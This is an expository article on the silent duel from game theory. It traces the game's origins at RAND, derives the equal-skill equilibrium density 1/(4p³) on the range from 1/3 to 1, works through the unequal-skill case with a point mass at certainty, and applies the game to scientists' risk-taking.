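# The silent duel: how much risk to take when only the boldest success wins and both players can fail

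## What is the silent duel?

The silent duel is a two-player game about how much risk to take. Each player makes one attempt and chooses how likely it is to succeed, without seeing the other's choice. If only one player succeeds, that player wins a prize. If both succeed, the prize goes to the player whose attempt was less likely to succeed, and if both fail, a coin toss decides who gets it. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, first studied the game in the late 1940s as a problem about two people with guns. It has since become the standard example of a *game of timing*, in which the players' only decision is when to act. Researchers now also use it to model competition between scientists.

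### One game, two sets of rules

In the version that gave the game its name, two duelists with one bullet each walk towards each other at a constant speed, and neither may stop or turn back. Either can fire at any moment. Both guns have silencers, so a player who is still standing does not know whether the other has fired and missed or still has the bullet. Teraoka (1979), in *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists*, has the players start 2 units apart at time 0 and meet at time 1. An *accuracy function* A(t) gives the chance that a shot at time t hits. It rises continuously from 0 at the start to 1 when the players meet. Waiting improves a player's aim, but it also gives the opponent longer to shoot first.

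In the other version, which Alpern and Howard (2018) describe in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, competitors choose the weight of a barbell, the height of a bar or the difficulty of a theorem. Each gets one attempt, without knowing what the others are trying or whether they have succeeded. Whoever succeeds at the hardest level wins the prize. Alpern and Howard concede that real high-jump competitions do not work like this, but a firm that offers a prize for the best solution to a technical problem is running a similar contest.

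Describing each shot by its chance of hitting, p = A(t), instead of by its time shows that these are the same game. Because accuracy always rises, each firing time corresponds to exactly one p, and an earlier time means a lower p. An early shot is therefore a hard task. If it hits, it wins the duel before the later shot can matter, just as success at a harder task beats success at an easier one.

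The winner is the same under either set of rules, even though a dead duelist can't fire, while in the contest both attempts always take place. The easier attempt only counts when the harder one has failed, and in that case both attempts take place in the duel too. The duelists also lose nothing by settling their plans beforehand. All they can learn during the walk is that they haven't been hit yet, and a plan to fire at a certain moment only takes effect if that is so.

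For equally skilled players, the switch to p removes the accuracy function from the problem altogether. Duelists whose aim improves slowly at first and quickly at the end will fire at different times from duelists whose aim improves steadily, but both pairs face the same choice among success probabilities. (With unequal players, one moment stands for two different values of p, which complicates things.)

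Researchers measure the choice in several ways. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) applies the contest version to scientists choosing research projects and calls a project's chance of success its "certainty". The table converts the common measures into p. Its example column assumes that accuracy rises linearly, A(t) = t.

| Measure | Used by | Conversion | When p = 0.4 | More risk means |
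|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing time t | Teraoka | p = A(t) | t = 0.4 | earlier |
| Distance apart d = 2(1 − t) | Teraoka | p = A(1 − d/2) | d = 1.2 | farther |
| Miss probability x | Alpern and Howard | p = 1 − x | x = 0.6 | higher x |
| Certainty | Gross and Bergstrom | p itself | 0.4 | lower certainty |

### The payoffs

Suppose the first player chooses success probability p, the second chooses q, and the two attempts succeed or fail independently. The first player scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The *payoff kernel* K(p, q) is the first player's expected score for each pair of choices.

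When p is lower than q, the first player has made the riskier attempt and wins whenever it succeeds, which happens with probability p. The second player wins only if the first fails and the second succeeds, with probability (1 − p)q. The same reasoning with the roles exchanged covers the case where p is higher, so:

- if p < q, K(p, q) = p − (1 − p)q = p − q + pq
- if p = q, K(p, q) = 0
- if p > q, K(p, q) = (1 − q)p − q = p − q − pq

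Yanovskaya's *Duel*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives the same kernel in terms of firing times. The first and last lines differ only in the sign of pq, the probability that both attempts succeed, in which case the riskier player wins. The game is hard because this term favours the riskier attempt, while p − q favours the safer one.

Suppose the first player chooses a success probability of 0.4 and the second chooses 0.7. The first player wins whenever they succeed, which has probability 0.4. The second wins only if they succeed and the first fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The first player's expected score is 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02, so the safer choice has a slight edge.

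The players could instead compete for a prize worth 1, with a coin toss for it if both fail. Each player then gains half of the 0.18 chance that both fail, so their expected winnings are 0.49 and 0.51, and the edge is still tiny. The same conversion works for every pair of choices. If W is the chance that the first player wins outright, L the chance that the second does, and D the chance that neither does, the first player's expected share of the prize is W + D/2. Since W + L + D = 1, this equals (1 + W − L)/2, or (1 + K)/2. Halving a score and adding a half never changes which of two choices is better, so the best play is the same whether a joint failure scores 0 or leads to a coin toss for the prize.

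The equivalence depends on players caring only about their expected winnings, so that a score of 0 is worth exactly as much to them as an even gamble between +1 and −1. Someone in an actual duel might much prefer both players surviving to that gamble. Teraoka's rules also give 0 when both die, which hardly anyone would value the same as both surviving. The prize version is easier to take literally, because after the coin toss each player either has the prize or doesn't.

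Under either scoring, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, 0 for the scores and 1 for the prize, which makes this a *constant-sum game*. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so they have no reason to cooperate. This depends on someone getting the prize when both players fail. If the organiser kept it, the expected winnings in the example would add up to only 0.82, and the total would vary with the players' choices.

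### Why the players randomise

Suppose the second player always chooses 0.7. If the first player also chooses 0.7, the first player's expected score is 0. If the first player chooses 0.69 instead, it rises to 0.69 − 0.70 + 0.483 = 0.473, because one percentage point of extra risk is enough to win every case in which both attempts succeed, nearly half of the total. The second player would then want to go below 0.69, and the two would keep undercutting each other until taking no risk became the better reply. Against an opponent who chooses 0.3, for example, the best reply is an attempt that is certain to succeed. It wins whenever the opponent fails, for an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The opponent would then do best to move up to just below certainty, and the undercutting would start again.

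A fixed choice such as 0.7 is a *pure strategy*. In a *mixed strategy*, the player draws a choice at random from a probability distribution. *Three Way Duels* (Ha, 2019) shows that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows each hand with probability one third has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. By contrast, a player who always shows rock loses every time to an opponent who has noticed.

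A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. In a two-player constant-sum game, the first player's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain expected payoff whatever the opponent does, and the second player's equilibrium strategy holds the first to no more than that. This payoff is the *value* of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game has a value if each player has finitely many choices. His theorem does not cover the silent duel, where players choose from a continuous range, but the duel does have an equilibrium. In it, equally skilled players draw p at random from the range between 1/3 and 1. The value is an expected score of 0, or half the prize, because the game is symmetric between them.

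### Two kinds of tie

A silent duel can end without an outright winner in two distinct ways. Both players may succeed at the same level, as when two duelists fire at the same instant and both hit, or two jumpers clear the same height. Or both may fail, which is called *joint failure*. The classical game scores both outcomes as 0.

Joint failure matters far more than a tie between successes. Both players can fail whenever neither has chosen certainty, and the probability of this, (1 − p)(1 − q), is often large. A tie between successes requires p and q to be exactly equal, which almost never happens when two players draw independently from a smooth distribution. The rule for equal successes determines what a player gains by undercutting, but it almost never applies in the equilibrium of the classical game.

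Alpern and Howard build this separation into their scoring. A successful attempt scores its miss probability, 1 − p, and a failed one scores −1, so even the easiest success, at p = 1, scores 0 and beats any failure. Players who tie on a success split the prize. If everyone fails, each receives a *consolation prize* c, which can be set independently of the rule for equal successes. With two players, c = 1/2 gives the classical duel and c = 0 gives a contest with no award for failure. Gross and Bergstrom draw lots between equally valuable successes, and in their main model they do not award an unclaimed prize.

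Equal successes matter in some relatives of the duel. *Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) surveys contests in which each player shoots at their own target and the event may stop at a random moment. The risk of a stop discourages long waits, and a player may put a *point mass*, a positive probability, on one exact firing time. The models differ in how much credit two players get for firing at the same moment. If both get full credit, only one player's equilibrium strategy has a point mass, but if the credit is reduced, both may have one, at different times.

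### From RAND to the textbooks

David Blackwell, a statistician at Howard University in Washington who spent several summers at RAND, gets most of the credit for the game. *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, a 2003 classroom activity sheet, reprints the account he gave in a 1985 interview. In a conversation among colleagues, somebody asked when to shoot if two people advance on each other with one bullet each and must keep advancing after a miss. They worked out the theory for audible shots in about a day. "Then I got the idea of making each gun silent," Blackwell recalled, and the problem became much more interesting mathematically.

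Telling the story again half a century later, in *An Oral History with David Blackwell* (2003), Blackwell explained that the audible duel has a definite time at which to fire, whereas the silent duel has none, and solving it means finding probability distributions over firing times. He counted his work on duels as one of the two most significant things he did at RAND, which he remembered as an informal place where anything to do with conflict was a fair subject.

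The surviving titles from 1949 show how quickly the idea spread. RAND's catalogue entry for Blackwell's friend and co-author, *M. A. Girshick*, lists a generalisation of the silent duel to arbitrary accuracy, so the basic game already had its name. Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that fires back intermittently. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that players in certain duels need not randomise if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. Alpern and Howard date the main period of this work to 1948–1952 and also name Max Shiffman and Irving Glicksberg as contributors. Some of the memoranda stayed classified until later.

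The theory then spread beyond RAND through books. Blackwell and Girshick published *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions* in 1954. Blackwell wrote the game theory and Girshick the statistics, and Blackwell described the book as collecting and organising existing work. The mathematician Samuel Karlin had studied games with infinitely many choices since at least *The Theory of Infinite Games* (Karlin, 1951), and his 1959 volume of the same title contains the solution of the silent duel that later authors usually cite. Melvin Dresher, a RAND mathematician, covered duels in *Games of Strategy* (1961), which RAND reissued in 2007.

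Blackwell said that he knew of no applications of his work on duels. He said he usually simplified a real situation until it became mathematically interesting and solvable, then didn't worry about what the answer meant for the original. Karlin, however, offered a civilian example, which Alpern and Howard retell. Two publishers must decide when to approach an author with a contract. Each wants to get there first, but the author won't be interested without having made enough progress on the book, so a publisher who approaches early risks wasting the attempt.

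Karlin's example of the two publishers is a good way to remember the game, but it fits the formulas only if the two approaches succeed or fail independently, so that one publisher's refusal doesn't change the other's chances. Suppose instead that the author becomes ready at some unknown date and signs with whoever asks first after that. One publisher asks when the chance that the author is ready is 0.4, and the other when it is 0.7. The later publisher then wins with probability 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, compared with 0.42 in the duel, and both fail with probability 0.3. If a coin toss settles the joint failures, the early publisher wins with probability 0.55, compared with 0.49 under the duel's formulas.

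## What do equally skilled players do?

Equally skilled players draw p at random from the range between 1/3 and 1, with density f(p) = 1/(4p³). This density favors risky attempts, and more than 60% of attempts are more likely to fail than to succeed. The explanation for the formula starts with what happens to a player whose choice the opponent can predict.

### Why every fixed choice loses

Suppose the player knows that the opponent always chooses q. The player's expected score is p − q + pq for an attempt riskier than q, and p − q − pq for a safer one. Both scores rise with p, so the player only needs to compare choosing p just below q, which earns almost q², with choosing certain success, which earns 1 − 2q.

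| Opponent's fixed choice q | Slight undercut earns about q² | Certainty earns 1 − 2q | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.80 | undercut |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.40 | undercut |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | undercut |
| 0.414 | 0.17 | 0.17 | either |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.40 | certainty |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | certainty |

The two replies are equally good when q² = 1 − 2q, so q = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The players undercut each other until q falls to this level, then choose certainty again. If they move in steps of one percentage point, they switch back at 0.41.

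Whatever q is, one of the two replies earns at least 0.17. This rules out any equilibrium in pure strategies, even one where the players choose different levels. A player can always score 0 by copying the opponent's choice, so neither can score less than 0 in equilibrium. Since the scores add up to 0, both must score exactly 0. But a player can earn at least 0.17 against any fixed choice, so at least one of them would want to switch.

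Gross and Bergstrom use a shorter version of the argument for their contest between scientists. They write that if all of a scientist's rivals choose the same p, the best response is a project that is very slightly riskier. That isn't quite right when p is low. In their game with two scientists, one prize and no award for joint failure, certainty is the better response to any p below 1/2. Their conclusion that the rivals can't all settle on the same p still holds, because choosing a slightly riskier project is always better than matching.

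The best fixed choice is 0.414. An opponent who knows about it can hold the player to an expected score of −0.17, or 41.4% of the prize instead of half. Ha does the same calculation for a fixed choice of 1/2, which is the correct choice in the noisy duel. In that duel, an opponent gains nothing by firing a moment earlier, because a player who hears the miss can wait until a hit is certain. In the silent duel, the player doesn't hear the miss and fires at 1/2 regardless. The opponent then wins about half the time and loses about a quarter of the time, so the player's expected score is about −1/4.

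A player has to randomise in the right proportions. Drawing p evenly from the whole range between 0 and 1 would leave the player worse off than a fixed 0.414, since an opponent could choose 0.707 every time and earn an expected 0.21.

### What the distribution must look like

The game is the same for both players, so we can look for a single mixed strategy that both can use. We can work out some of its features with simple arguments before calculating anything.

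The equilibrium strategy can't have a point mass, meaning a single success probability p that is chosen with positive probability. Alpern and Howard show this with another undercutting argument. If there were a point mass, both players would sometimes choose that p and tie when both succeeded. Either player could choose a slightly lower p instead and win outright in those cases, while barely reducing their own chance of success. The argument doesn't apply at p = 0, where no lower p exists, but an attempt that never succeeds is worse than any other.

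The range must also extend up to certainty. Suppose neither player ever chose a success chance above 0.8. A player at 0.8 would be making the safer attempt and could win only if the opponent failed. Moving up to 1 would not put the player behind any more of the opponent's attempts, and it would remove the player's own risk of failure. Gross and Bergstrom give this argument for their contest, and it also applies to the classical duel, where, if the opponent fails, a success earns the whole prize and a failure earns half. The range cannot have a gap in the middle for the same reason, because a player at the lower edge could move to the upper edge without falling behind any more of the opponent's attempts.

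That leaves a smooth density over a single interval from some lowest level a to 1. RAND's *On Games of Timing* finds the same form for a symmetric game of timing and shows that the strategy is unique, though in some games it also puts positive probability on exactly 0.

### Deriving the density

A player who mixes between several choices must expect the same payoff from each, or they would do better to drop the worse ones. In equilibrium, the opponent's density f must therefore make the player indifferent between all levels from a to 1. Because the game is symmetric and has value 0, each of these levels must give an expected payoff of 0. Ha uses this condition to solve the duel in the following steps.

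Let m be the opponent's overall chance of success, which is the mean of q. Let S(p) be the chance that the opponent succeeds with an attempt riskier than p. The opponent chooses level q with density f(q) and then succeeds with probability q, so S(p) is the integral of q f(q) from a to p. Its slope is p f(p), and S(1) = m.

The player's score against a particular q is p − q, plus pq if the opponent's attempt is safer and minus pq if it is riskier. Averaging over the opponent's draws gives

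E(p) = p − m + p(m − S(p)) − pS(p) = p(1 + m) − m − 2pS(p).

This must equal 0 at every level in the range, so its slope must also be 0 there:

1 + m − 2S(p) − 2p² f(p) = 0.

The unknown number m is still in the way. Differentiating again removes it:

−6p f(p) − 2p² f′(p) = 0, or p f′(p) = −3f(p).

This equation means that a small percentage rise in p lowers the density by three times that percentage, so the density must be f(p) = k/p³ for some constant k.

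Differentiating has discarded information about the level of E(p), so the remaining step is to put the density back into the original condition. With f(q) = k/q³, the integrals are S(p) = k(1/a − 1/p) and m = k(1/a − 1). The expected score becomes

E(p) = p(1 + m − 2k/a) + (2k − m).

A straight line is 0 along a whole interval only if both brackets are 0. From the right-hand bracket, m = 2k, so 1/a − 1 = 2 and a = 1/3. The left-hand bracket is then 1 + 2k − 6k, which gives k = 1/4. The density is therefore

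f(p) = 1/(4p³) for p between 1/3 and 1, and 0 elsewhere.

Its integral over the range is (9 − 1)/8 = 1, as a probability distribution requires.

### Checking every reply

The derivation only ensured that the opponent does equally well at every level between 1/3 and 1. An equilibrium also requires that no level below 1/3 does better.

Suppose one player uses the density and the second replies with a fixed t between 1/3 and 1. The first player succeeds with something riskier than t with probability S(t) = 3/4 − 1/(4t). The second player wins by succeeding when this doesn't happen, which has probability t(1 − S(t)) = (1 + t)/4. The first player fails half the time, so both fail with probability (1 − t)/2. The second player loses with the remaining probability, which is also (1 + t)/4, so the expected score is 0 for every such t.

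If t is below 1/3, the reply is always the riskier attempt. It wins with probability t and loses with probability (1 − t)/2, so its expected score, (3t − 1)/2, is negative.

| Fixed reply t | Wins | Loses | Both fail | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

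A player who uses the density can therefore count on at least an even share of the prize against any opponent, including one who randomises. The score of a random reply is just an average of the scores of fixed replies.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it may earn less than one that takes advantage of an opponent's mistakes, as Kun (2019) points out in *silent duels parsing the construction*. In the duel, the difference can be as large as the game allows. Against an opponent who always waits for certainty, the density earns 0, while a fixed choice of 0.99 earns 0.98. The density profits from an opponent's mistake only when the opponent chooses a value below 1/3.

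A player needs to randomise using the density because it leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The table shows that always choosing 0.7 does just as well against an opponent who uses the density. But an opponent who noticed the habit would choose slightly less than 0.7 and earn about 0.49.

### Where the one-third comes from

A short argument without calculus gives the lower limit of the range. It is easiest to follow when the prize is 1 and a coin toss awards it if both players fail. Each player's expected share must then be 1/2.

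The safest possible attempt never fails, but it loses whenever the opponent succeeds, because the opponent's attempt is almost surely riskier. It wins exactly when the opponent fails, so for it to be worth 1/2, the opponent must fail half the time.

Now take the riskiest attempt that anyone makes, at level a. Nothing beats it if it succeeds, which has probability a. If it fails, the player can still get the prize, but only if the opponent also fails and the coin falls the right way. That has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The attempt is therefore worth

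a + (1 − a)/4,

and setting this equal to 1/2 gives a = 1/3.

A successful attempt at 1/3 already beats every successful rival, so a lower attempt, such as one at 0.2, gains no further advantage and fails more often.

The same reasoning gives the whole distribution. Let H(p) = 1 − S(p) be the chance that a success at level p wins the prize. Since a failure is worth 1/4 whatever the level, indifference requires pH(p) + (1 − p)/4 = 1/2, so H(p) = 1/4 + 1/(4p). A success at 1/3 always wins, one at 1/2 wins three times in four, and one at 1 wins half the time. Alpern and Howard take this route in their proof, solving for the distribution of results, with failures counted as the lowest result, and then working back to the distribution of attempts. The slope of S(p) is 1/(4p²), and dividing it by p gives the density of attempts, so this method takes one differentiation instead of two.

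### Why the risky end is so crowded

The density falls from 6.75 at p = 1/3 to 0.25 at p = 1, so attempts near p = 1/3 are 27 times as common as attempts near p = 1. This difference comes from what a player gains and loses by making a slightly safer attempt.

Raising a player's chance of success by one percentage point turns a failure into a success once in a hundred attempts. That change is worth three times as much at the risky end of the range as at the safe end. At a 1/3 chance, a success is sure to win, so the gain over a failure is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the prize. Near certainty, a success wins only half the time, so the gain is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

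The drawback of moving to a slightly safer attempt is that the opponent's attempt may lie in the narrow strip the player has just crossed. The player would have beaten that attempt before the move and now loses to it, but this matters only if both attempts succeed. Both succeed about one time in nine when each has a chance of success near 1/3, and almost always when success is nearly certain. An opponent's attempt in the strip therefore deters the move only about a ninth as much at the bottom of the range as at the top.

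For the player to be indifferent, the loss must equal the gain everywhere. The gain is three times as large at the risky end as at the safe end, and each nearby attempt deters a ninth as much, so attempts must be 3 × 9 = 27 times as dense there. At a general level p, the balance is p² f(p) = 1/(4p), which gives the formula f(p) = 1/(4p³).

So risky attempts earn the same as safe ones, not more, because so many attempts cluster at the risky end. If the opponent made fewer risky attempts, the player could switch from the riskiest attempt to a safer one with little fear of losing to a bolder success.

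The two ends of the range also correspond to different ways of winning. According to Gross and Bergstrom, a player in a small contest can try something risky and hope it works, or play safe and hope the competition fails. A player who chooses a 1/3 chance of success is doing the first, and a player who chooses certain success is doing the second. The duel's equilibrium includes both choices and everything in between.

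### What happens when both play this way

Adding up the density from 1/3 gives the distribution function, the probability that a player's choice is p or lower:

F(p) = (9 − 1/p²)/8.

| Share of attempts at or below p | p |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 |
| 25% | 0.378 |
| 50% | 0.447 |
| 75% | 0.577 |
| 90% | 0.745 |
| 100% | 1 |

The median success probability p is 1/√5, or about 0.447. The mean is 1/2, higher than the median because a few very safe attempts pull it up. Only 7% of attempts have a p above 0.8. About 40% have a p below 0.414, the level at which players who respond to each other's last choice would stop going lower. If a player knows the opponent's level, it is never worth going more than slightly below it, but when that level is uncertain, a lower p undercuts more of the attempts the opponent might make.

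A player can follow this strategy by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and choosing p = 1/√(9 − 8u). For example, u = 0.2 gives p = 0.37, and u = 0.9 gives p = 0.75.

Each player succeeds half the time, and the two draws are independent. Both therefore fail in a quarter of duels, both succeed in another quarter, and exactly one succeeds in the remaining half. Each player wins outright with probability 3/8 and by coin toss with probability 1/8, for a total of 1/2.

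Of every 12 duels, the riskier attempt wins 5 on average, the safer attempt wins 4, and 3 end in joint failure. Players can't exploit this by taking more risk, because they choose only their own p, and whether theirs is the riskier attempt depends on the opponent. A player can be sure of making the riskier attempt only by choosing a p of 1/3 or below. At 1/3, the player wins 4 duels out of 12 and loses 4, and so still only breaks even.

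### Firing times and the shape of the accuracy function

For equally skilled duelists, choosing when to fire amounts to choosing a success probability p, whatever their shared accuracy function A(t). Each can therefore draw p from the density and fire when A(t) = p. No firing time beats this strategy, because no p beats it in the original game.

Converting the density from p to t multiplies it by A′(t), the slope of the accuracy function, so the density of firing times is A′(t)/(4A(t)³), starting when A(t) = 1/3. Kun finds the same starting point and the same ratio of A′ to A³ in a 1957 paper by the mathematician Rodrigo Restrepo, who solved silent duels in which the players may have many shots, with the single-shot duel as the simplest case.

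| Shared accuracy A(t) | Earliest shot | Median shot | Density of firing times |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t (aim improves early) | 0.111 | 0.200 | 1/(8t²) |
| t (aim improves steadily) | 0.333 | 0.447 | 1/(4t³) |
| t² (aim improves late) | 0.577 | 0.669 | 1/(2t⁵) |

The duelists in the bottom row always walk more than half the distance before firing, and those in the top row have usually fired by then. But the risks are the same in every row. The earliest shot hits with probability 1/3, the median shot hits with probability 0.447, and both players miss in a quarter of the duels.

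In these examples, shots are most frequent at the start of the firing period. Kun wondered whether the density of firing times could ever rise instead, tried polynomials, square roots, logarithms and exponentials, and found no example. Working backwards from the distribution function produces one. In it, accuracy climbs to 1/3 by the middle of the walk and then follows 1/√(9 − 4s − 4s²), where s is the fraction of the second half that has passed. Accuracy still rises steadily to 1 at the end, but the density of firing times triples between the middle of the walk and the end. Most shots come late because accuracy stays low for longer. The players still mostly choose low success probabilities, even though the firing times alone don't show it.

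The players do need to share the same accuracy function and be able to choose any level from 1/3 to 1. They don't need levels below 1/3, and Ha confirms that the solution is the same when the duel starts with an accuracy above zero but no more than 1/3. Because real players may have only a limited list of options, Romanuke (2025), in *Pure strategy solutions of the silent duel on the uniform lattice*, studies duels with a finite number of firing moments. When there are few enough moments, a fixed choice can be optimal after all.

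## What changes when one player is more skilled?

A more skilled player wins more often, but the two players' choices stay close together. Gross and Bergstrom plot a contest between two researchers in which the weaker one succeeds with probability p² at any project where the stronger one succeeds with probability p. The stronger player wins about 62% of contests, including those decided by a coin toss after both players fail. Both players choose from the same range of projects in the same proportions, except that about 7% of the time the weaker player chooses a project that can't fail, which wins only if the rival fails.

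### One task, two chances of success

When the players are equally skilled, a single chance of success describes each task. When one is more skilled, each task t has two success probabilities, P(t) for the stronger player and Q(t) for the weaker. A higher t means an easier task or, in the duel, a later shot. Kun sets out Restrepo's 1957 assumptions that both functions rise continuously from 0 to 1 and that both players know both functions.

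In Gross and Bergstrom's example, when the stronger player has a 90% chance of succeeding at a task, the weaker player has an 81% chance. When the stronger player's chance is 50%, the weaker player's is 25%, and when the stronger player's is 30%, the weaker player's is 9%. The players are equally likely to succeed only at the easiest task, where neither can fail.

The payoff kernel keeps its form because whoever succeeds at the harder task still wins. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics also gives this form for unequal players. If the stronger player chooses t and succeeds with probability P(t), and the weaker player chooses u and succeeds with probability Q(u), then K(t, u) is P(t) − Q(u) + P(t)Q(u) when t is the harder task and P(t) − Q(u) − P(t)Q(u) when t is the easier one.

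The game is no longer symmetric, so we have to calculate its value v, the stronger player's expected score, along with the strategies.

### Deriving the two densities

As before, each player must choose so that the opponent does equally well at every task in the range. The weaker player's density therefore follows from the stronger player's indifference among these tasks, and the stronger player's density follows from the weaker player's indifference.

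Let M be the weaker player's overall chance of success, and let S(t) be the chance that the weaker player succeeds at a task harder than t. Averaging the kernel over the weaker player's choices gives the stronger player's expected score at task t:

P(t)(1 + M − 2S(t)) − M.

This must equal v throughout the range. Moving M across and dividing by P(t) gives

1 + M − 2S(t) = (v + M)/P(t).

If g is the weaker player's density, S(t) has slope Q(t)g(t). Differentiating both sides therefore gives 2Q(t)g(t) = (v + M)P′(t)/P(t)², so

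g(t) = k₂ P′(t)/(P(t)² Q(t)),

where k₂ = (v + M)/2. The same steps with the roles exchanged give the stronger player's density:

f(t) = k₁ Q′(t)/(Q(t)² P(t)).

If P and Q are both equal to p, each formula becomes the k/p³ of the equal-skill game.

The formula for g shows how often the weaker player must make attempts to stop the stronger player from waiting. Where P rises quickly, waiting improves the stronger player's chances a lot, so the weaker player must make more attempts there to deter it. Only attempts that would succeed are a deterrent, so the weaker player also needs more of them where Q is low. The two factors of P in the denominator are there for the same reasons as in the equal-skill game: the deterrent matters only when the stronger player would have succeeded, and a success is worth more at a harder task.

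### Where the range starts

The hardest task in both players' ranges is the same. Ha explains why by supposing that one player sometimes attempts tasks harder than any the opponent tries. Those attempts would win whenever they succeeded, but an attempt at the opponent's hardest task would also win whenever it succeeded, and it would succeed more often. The player would therefore give up the harder tasks.

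The densities alone may not add up to a full strategy, because a player may also put a point mass on certainty. A player with a point mass anywhere else would gain by moving it once the opponent responded. If the weaker player often chose one particular task, the stronger player would avoid slightly easier tasks, since a slightly harder one would do much better. The weaker player could then move to a slightly easier task without being overtaken any more often. At certainty there is no easier task to move to, so the point mass can stay.

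Only one player can have it, though, because if both did, either could gain by undercutting the other.

The size of the point mass and the start of the range come from two conditions. Call the common start a and the weaker player's point mass δ. At the start, S is 0, so the indifference condition becomes 1 + M = 2k₂/P(a). Just short of certainty, the weaker player's only remaining successes are the δ at certainty itself, so S = M − δ and the condition becomes 1 − M + 2δ = 2k₂. Adding the two removes M:

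k₂(1 + 1/P(a)) = 1 + δ.

The density must also integrate to the probability not placed at certainty, so k₂ times the integral of P′/(P²Q) from a to 1 equals 1 − δ. The stronger player's strategy satisfies the same two conditions with P and Q exchanged.

Without a point mass, each player's pair of conditions determines a starting task. If the two starting tasks agree, neither player needs a point mass. If they differ, Ha, following Karlin, uses the easier one for both players. The player whose own conditions gave the harder starting task then has the point mass.

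### The example in numbers

We can measure each task by the stronger player's success probability p, so that P = p and the weaker player's success probability is Q = p². The stronger player's density is then k₁ × 2p/(p⁴ × p) = 2k₁/p⁴, and the weaker player's is k₂/p⁴.

Suppose the stronger player has no point mass. The two conditions are

k₁(1 + 1/a²) = 1 and (2k₁/3)(1/a³ − 1) = 1.

Eliminating k₁ leaves 5a³ + 3a − 2 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1, a ≈ 0.481. The weaker player's conditions without a point mass would give a start of about 0.455. That can't be the common start, because the stronger player would then need a point mass of about −0.05, and probabilities can't be negative. Starting at 0.481 gives a proper strategy for each player:

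- The stronger player uses the density 0.376/p⁴ between 0.481 and 1.
- The weaker player uses the density 0.348/p⁴ over the same range and chooses certainty with probability 0.073.

The value is (1 − 3a²)/(1 + a²), or about 0.248, which corresponds to 62.4% of the prize. Ha uses rounded figures for the same example and gets 0.249.

The next table gives each player's expected share from a fixed choice while the opponent keeps to the equilibrium strategy.

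| Task, by the stronger player's p | Stronger player's share | Weaker player's chance of success | Weaker player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.493 | 0.09 | 0.261 |
| 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.231 | 0.376 |
| 0.7 | 0.624 | 0.49 | 0.376 |
| Just below 1 | 0.624 | Almost 1 | 0.376 |
| Exactly 1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.376 |

Neither player can gain by switching strategies. The stronger player's share drops at a success probability of exactly 1 because an attempt there only ties with the weaker player's certain successes. An attempt just short of certainty beats those successes and almost never fails.

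The stronger player succeeds in 62.4% of attempts and receives the same share of the prize. A weaker player who chooses certainty gets the prize whenever the stronger player fails, and only then, so this choice earns 37.6%. Since certainty is one of the weaker player's equilibrium choices, all the others must earn the same, which leaves 62.4% for the stronger player.

Of every 100 contests, the stronger player wins about 52 outright and the weaker player about 27. Both fail in the other 21, and the coin toss splits those evenly.

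The stronger player has almost the same advantage whether the duel is silent or noisy. In the noisy duel with the same accuracy functions, Ha finds that both players should wait until p = 0.618, when the stronger player's chance of hitting equals the weaker player's chance of missing. The stronger player then wins 61.8% of the time.

### Why the weaker player sometimes plays safe

Both densities in the example are proportional to 1/p⁴. The weaker player therefore uses the same strategy as the stronger player, except that 7.3% of the time they choose an attempt that is certain to succeed. The same pattern holds whenever the weaker player's chance of success is a fixed power of the stronger player's, such as p³ or p⁵, although the percentage changes.

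Suppose the weaker player copied the stronger player's distribution exactly, without the 7.3%. The stronger player would then expect a score of 0.271 from the hardest task in the range, but only 0.189 from a task almost certain to succeed. The weaker player would fail at hard tasks so often that the stronger player would have no reason to try anything easier than 0.481.

Moving some of the weaker player's attempts to certainty closes this gap. It lowers the stronger player's score at the hardest task, because a certain success wins every time the stronger player fails. It also raises the stronger player's score just short of certainty, because the stronger player can now beat those certain successes by taking slightly more risk. With 7.3% of the weaker player's attempts at certainty, both scores are 0.248. Ha describes the certain shot as the weaker duelist's way to remain a threat until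 the end.

### Does more skill mean more risk?

Gross and Bergstrom interpret the example to mean that researchers take more risk as they or their competitors become more skilled. In their plot, the stronger researcher's projects are stochastically riskier, meaning that for any given level of difficulty, the stronger researcher is at least as likely as the weaker one to choose a harder project. Both take less risk than two strong researchers would. The plot uses the coin-toss rule, while their own model leaves the prize unawarded if both researchers fail, but they expect skill to have the same qualitative effect under either rule. They also expect this effect in contests with more players and prizes, though nobody has proved it.

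The comparison below also includes a contest between two weak players. It measures every task by the strong player's chance of success, so a lower figure means a harder task.

| Contest | Player | Hardest task tried | Median task | Player's own success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong players | Either | 0.333 | 0.447 | 50% |
| One of each | Stronger | 0.481 | 0.585 | 62% |
| One of each | Weaker | 0.481 | 0.598 | 45% |
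| Two weak players | Either | 0.577 | 0.669 | 50% |

A strong player attempts easier tasks against a weak opponent than against another strong one. A weak opponent is unlikely to succeed at the hard tasks, so there is less danger in choosing an easier one.

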